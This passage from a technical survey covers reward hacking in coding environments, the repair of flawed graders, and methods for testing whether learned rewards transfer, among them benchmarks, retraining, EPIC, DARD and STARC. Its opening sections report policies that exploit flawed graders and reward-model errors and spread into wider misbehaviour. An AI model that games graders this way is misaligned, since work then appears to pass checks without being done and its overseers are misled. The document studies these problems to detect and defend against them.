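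Later attempts to reproduce the result with open models have found weaker or inconsistent effects. MacDiarmid and colleagues also gave the model knowledge of the exploits and chose vulnerable environments, so their rates don't show how often ordinary training would lead to wider misbehaviour. Their finding concerns flawed graders in coding environments. It isn't direct evidence about errors in a reward model fitted to human preferences, although a policy can exploit those errors too.

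### Repairing the environment or the reward

A designer who discovers an exploit can change the environment so that the exploit no longer works, or stop rewarding it. Xiaomi did both. It removed leaked solutions before training, and during training it used a language-model grader to look for remaining exploits and set their reward to zero. In the group of four attempts, this changes the rewards to 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average falls to 0.5, and the exploit's reward relative to the average goes from +0.25 to −0.5.

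The grader can also distinguish between the two real solutions without a unit test that specifies what makes one better. Suppose it gives one a quality factor of 1 and the other a factor of 0.5. It multiplies their differences from the average by these factors, which gives 0.5 and 0.25, and then scales both up so they again add up to 1. The better solution ends with +0.67 and the other with +0.33.

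For some tasks on which the model usually succeeded, Xiaomi used rubrics that it had prepared in advance:

reward = test result × solution score × behaviour score

A solution that passes the tests with scores of 0.8 and 0.9 earns their product, 0.72, while one that fails the tests earns zero whatever its scores. Both of Xiaomi's methods can therefore lower the reward for a bad solution that passed, but they can't raise the reward for a good solution that the tests wrongly rejected. The designer has to correct the tests to fix that, so the audits before training matter even with a good grader.

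Repairs to the environment prevent only the exploits that someone has found, and Xiaomi notes that a policy may discover new ones as it changes. It is also hard to use repairs to build in a preference for code that is simple to maintain.

None of these works compares the two repairs directly. Xiaomi's figure of less than 2% comes from a run that used both, so it doesn't show what either achieved alone. Xiaomi tested the online grader separately on coding tasks by training a smaller model with and without it. Without the grader, rollouts quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the success rate became hard to improve. With it, the success rate continued to rise through step 52, and the code tended to be more precise and easier to maintain. This is evidence for repairing the reward, but Xiaomi did no matching run without the environment repairs.

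ReSyn's comparison also concerns the reward, since it varied how the grader obtained the correct answer. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing exploits and changing the instruction could each reduce wider misbehaviour. Preventing an exploit also stops the model from learning it, while changing the instruction leaves the exploit in place. A fair test would train the same model on the same tasks with neither measure, each alone, and both, and have people judge the results without seeing the training scores.

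Grading also has to be paid for again in each new run, whereas a repaired environment can be reused. In Xiaomi's largest run, grading took 12.7% of the computing cost, or about $330,000 of $2.6 million. Xiaomi doesn't say how much its repairs cost. Noronha and colleagues also point out that language-model judges can favour longer answers or answers in a particular position. A policy trained on such a judge could learn to exploit these biases.

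Only some of the checks in Xiaomi's pipeline would be useful for a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Rerunning the scoring would help little, because a reward model with fixed parameters can give the same rollout the same score in all eight reruns and still reward the wrong cue. Independent audits and a deliberate search for high-scoring bad behaviour would be more useful, because both can reveal where the score differs from what people want.

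## Testing whether a learned reward holds in a new environment

A designer can test a learned reward by checking it against new comparisons, training a new policy on it, or measuring its distance from the true reward. Inspecting which inputs affect the learned reward can then suggest further tests.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The easiest test is to set some comparisons aside before fitting the reward model and count how often the model agrees with them. These comparisons usually come from the same environments and policies as the training comparisons, so they have the same gaps in coverage. This is how the reward models Tien and colleagues tested could be more than 90% accurate and still produce poor policies.

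Benchmarks for language-model reward models apply this test on a larger scale. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues also checked whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is in practice.

The benchmark scores predicted performance well in best-of-N sampling, where a fixed language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. With N = 16, the correlation between benchmark score and average performance on other tasks was 0.87 across 113 reward models.

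Benchmark scores were a much weaker guide to results in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues trained policies on 17 reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. Low-scoring reward models tended to give worse policies, but those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Performance dropped sharply, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models, if the reward model and the policy started from different language models or were trained on different prompts. The benchmark probably predicts best-of-N results better because best-of-N sampling never changes the policy that writes the responses.

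Other recent results also suggest caution:

- *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks. The learned reward rose steadily during training with either one, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.
- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher benchmark score did not necessarily give a better chat model. Training with a reward model of 7 billion parameters tended to make answers longer, while one of 72 billion kept their length much more stable.
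- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) gives rank correlations with PPO results of 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37 for three benchmarks of personal preferences. All three are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the test ranked only six reward models, so even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

A benchmark can help a designer rule out poor reward models, but it is less useful for choosing among good ones. Malik and colleagues advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

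### Training a fresh policy

The retraining test measures the behaviour that a learned reward produces. The designer holds the learned reward fixed, uses it to train a new policy in an environment that supplied no data for learning the reward, and scores that policy under the true reward. Fu et al. and Kleine Buening et al. tested their methods this way.

The test requires a new policy because some algorithms train a policy and a reward together, and the reward may be accurate only in the states that policy visits. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, found this with AIRL in a simulated maze. The policies trained alongside two AIRL rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward (−5.2). New policies trained on the finished rewards in the same maze scored −27.3 and −30.7. One of these rewards depended only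 on the state, and Fu and colleagues had successfully transferred a reward of that kind in the same maze task, so the outcome may depend on details of the training.

A language-model agent can't start from random parameters, but the designer can start every run from the same reference model. That model should not have been trained on the reward being tested.

The final score must not come from the learned reward, since a policy that exploits that reward's errors would score well. In a simulator, the designer often has the true reward. Otherwise, people have to judge the new runs, preferably without knowing how the reward model scored them.

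Gleave and colleagues point out that a bad reward can pass this test and a good one can fail it. A good reward can fail because the training algorithm didn't find a good policy. To check for this, the designer can train another policy on the true reward in the same environment. If the true reward is unavailable, a person can demonstrate the task instead. If the demonstration scores higher on the learned reward than the policy trained on it, that policy has not fully optimised the learned reward.

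A bad reward can also pass a retraining test. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained on this reward correctly chooses A. If A is unavailable in the next environment, the policy chooses C, the worst option. Retraining reveals this error only if A is unavailable in at least one of the test environments.

### EPIC: comparing rewards directly

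A distance between rewards avoids training a policy. Simply subtracting one reward from the other would be misleading, because doubling every reward or adding potential shaping changes the numbers but not the best policy. Gleave and colleagues' EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) allows for both. It first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S, A, S′)]

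where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the reward of every step out of s, so it lowers the average reward of those steps by the same amount. Subtracting that average cancels Φ(s). The other two terms cancel Φ(s′) and the constants left over.

The next step is to sample transitions from a chosen coverage distribution and compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The EPIC distance is

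D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

This is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Say the true reward is 1 for reaching the goal square and 0 for any other square. The learned reward is the same, except that it gives 2 for a square X behind a wall. For rewards that depend only on the square reached, the first step just subtracts a constant, so ρ is the correlation between the original rewards. If 10% of the sampled transitions end at the goal, the distance depends on how many end at X:

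| Share of samples ending at X | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.998 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.56 |

In all four rows, a policy trained on the learned reward goes to X and earns nothing under the true reward if X and the goal are equally far from the start and the run ends at either.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward of this kind, called Mirage, and compared it with learned rewards in their maze. The test maze had its wall in a different place. Random coverage comes from a policy that acts at random, and mixed coverage combines that policy with an expert.

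| Reward | EPIC distance, random coverage | EPIC distance, mixed coverage | Return in training maze | Return in test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
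| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC separated the two learned rewards that worked from the two that failed, even though its samples came only from the training maze. Under random coverage, however, Mirage looked better than any of the four learned rewards. In the test maze, the policy trained on the reward fitted to comparisons earned a higher return than the one trained on the true reward, which suggests that policy training added some noise to the returns.

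Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the learned reward's best policy is at most

16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ is the overall size of the true reward. K is a coverage coefficient, which limits how much more often either reward's best policy makes a transition than the coverage distribution does. In the second row of the example with X, K is at least 10,000. With γ = 0.9, the bound is then over 50,000 times ‖R‖₂, so the small distance guarantees nothing useful.

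EPIC can also detect errors that retraining misses. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards in a small grid with a cliff. The rewards have the same best route if every move succeeds, but if the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes a detour away from the cliff worthwhile. Retraining without slips would not reveal this difference, whereas EPIC measures a distance of 0.27 between the rewards.

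Like retraining, EPIC needs a true reward to compare against. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a proxy fitted to a large set of human data, or looking for clusters of similar rewards learned by different methods. But if all the training data shares a misleading cue, the largest cluster may consist of rewards that depend on that cue.

### DARD: using the dynamics

Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, it evaluates rewards on transitions that can't happen, such as a robot jumping across a room. This is deliberate, since such transitions may become possible under new dynamics. But the reward model was never trained on them, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary.

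Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, propose a distance called DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance). It changes the first step to

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ R(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S′, A, S″)]

Here a model of the dynamics samples S′ from the states that can follow s, and S″ from the states that can follow s′, so most of the transitions are realistic. The last term can still pair states that don't follow each other, but those states are usually close together. The correlation step is the same as before.

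Wulfe and colleagues tested the distances on a simulated arm that reaches for a target and on an agent that avoids bouncing balls. The results in the table use coverage from random actions.

| Task | Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls | Fitted to reward labels | 0.69 | 0.03 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing balls | Fitted to comparisons | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 |
| Arm | Fitted to reward labels | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
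| Arm | Fitted to comparisons | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

Policies trained on the true reward scored 9.6 with the balls and 82.4 with the arm. EPIC rated both learned rewards for the balls as almost unrelated to the true reward, although both led to good policies. For the arm, it ranked the two learned rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranked the rewards correctly in both tasks, but its values were hard to interpret, since a reward with a distance of 0.11 led to a good policy with the balls, while one with a distance of 0.06 led to a failure with the arm.

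This test is small, and Wulfe and colleagues chose inputs for the ball task that would make reward models unreliable on impossible transitions. They also found that DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, because noise in the reward model then outweighs the differences in reward. DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay similar, so a designer who expects new dynamics should use a model of the new environment.

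### STARC: a guarantee about regret

EPIC and DARD remove potential shaping but not S′-redistribution, the reshuffling of reward among an action's possible outcomes. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that remove both. One way to do so is to pick any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and compute

C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γ V(S′)]

where S′ follows from s and a under the environment's dynamics, and V is the value of following π under R. Dividing the result by its overall size removes differences in scale, and the last step measures how far apart the two rewards are. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) scales the distance so that 0 means the same ranking of policies and 1 the opposite ranking.

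Suppose the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Skalse and colleagues prove that switching from π₁ to π₂ then loses at most

U × (best possible true return − worst possible true return) × d

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for the environment. They also prove a matching lower bound, with a different constant, on the worst loss that such a switch can cause. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss relative to the available range of returns. EPIC's bound doesn't have this property, because the size of a reward can be large even when every policy earns nearly the same return.

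The guarantee holds only for the dynamics used in the calculation. In the earlier example with actions L and R, the true and shaped rewards have a STARC distance of 0 in the original environment. In a new environment where L ends the episode immediately, the two rewards rank policies in opposite order and the distance is 1. A test of transfer should therefore use samples from the new environment.

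Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance computed in the same way. They used no learned rewards, so the test leaves out the errors on impossible transitions that caused problems for EPIC in the bouncing balls environment.

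The proofs also require a finite number of states and actions. In a continuous arm task, Skalse and colleagues had to use samples to estimate the distance between rewards, which ranges from 0 to 2. The estimate for two equivalent rewards was 0.90 when it should have been 0. The estimates still ranked four altered rewards in the expected order, from equivalent to opposite, so in such tasks the ranking is more informative than the estimated distances themselves.

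### Inspecting what a reward responds to

A learned reward can be inspected without knowing the true reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) used saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an image affects the reward model's output, and then tested the resulting guesses by editing the images.

In one grid world, the agent earned 1 for covering a goal block in either the top left or bottom right corner. The learned reward model took images from before and after each move, but a saliency map showed that its output depended mostly on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the output depended on whether a goal block was still visible. When they deleted the block without moving the agent onto it, the output was close to 1. When they added a second block and put the agent on one of the two, the output was close to 0.

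Yet this faulty reward worked in a new environment with goals in both corners. It was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, which was enough to train a policy as good as one trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues note that the learned reward would fail badly if some object could remove all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward relied on the score display. Hiding the score made the reward much noisier, but a policy trained on it still earned 540 points, compared with 712 when the score was visible. The scores of policies trained on the true reward fell further, from 1,746 to 934. Inspecting a learned reward can therefore reveal a suspicious cue, but not whether that cue will harm the policy. Inspection is mainly useful for choosing which environment to test next, such as one with an object that removes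 goals.

### A test protocol

These tests can be combined as follows:

1. Before collecting any preference data, set aside whole environments. Holding out single runs isn't enough, because the remaining runs come from the same environment.
2. Fit the reward model on the other environments and fix its parameters.
3. Make a copy of a training environment for each factor in the table below, and change only that factor. Include both a small and a large change, since an agent in the cheese maze could keep relying on location when the cheese moved only slightly.
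4. In each copy, train several fresh policies on the learned reward. Use the same algorithm and amount of training throughout, and train others on the true reward where possible.
5. Score all the policies under the true reward or have people compare their runs. Record the learned reward as well.
6. Test a few environments where several factors change at once.

| Factor to vary | Example | Likely fault if true return falls but learned reward stays high |
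|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | L ends the episode at once | The reward contains shaping that fits only the old dynamics |
| Start states | The spoon starts behind the patient's head | The data had no comparisons from there |
| Layout | The green goal moves out of the corner | The reward depends on location |
| Appearance | The goal changes colour | The reward depends on colour |
| Task | The robot washes up instead of bringing coffee | The reward still includes the old task's goal |
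| Starting policy | A different language model trains on the same tasks | The reward is accurate only for the original model's behaviour |

If both the true return and the learned reward are low, the training algorithm may be at fault. The policy trained on the true reward helps to check this. People should also make new judgments for each changed environment, because the change may affect what they want.

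With six factors and two settings for each, testing every combination would take 64 environments. A smaller set of eight would include the original, six environments that each change one factor, and one that changes all six. If eight is still too many to retrain in, the learned reward's accuracy on comparisons from each environment can help decide where to start. A STARC distance can also help if the true reward is available. The samples used to estimate that distance should include runs from a policy trained on the learned reward, since these are the most likely to reach a square like X.

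Once the designer has used results from an environment to correct the reward model, that environment is part of the training process. The final test needs environments that nobody has used to correct the model.
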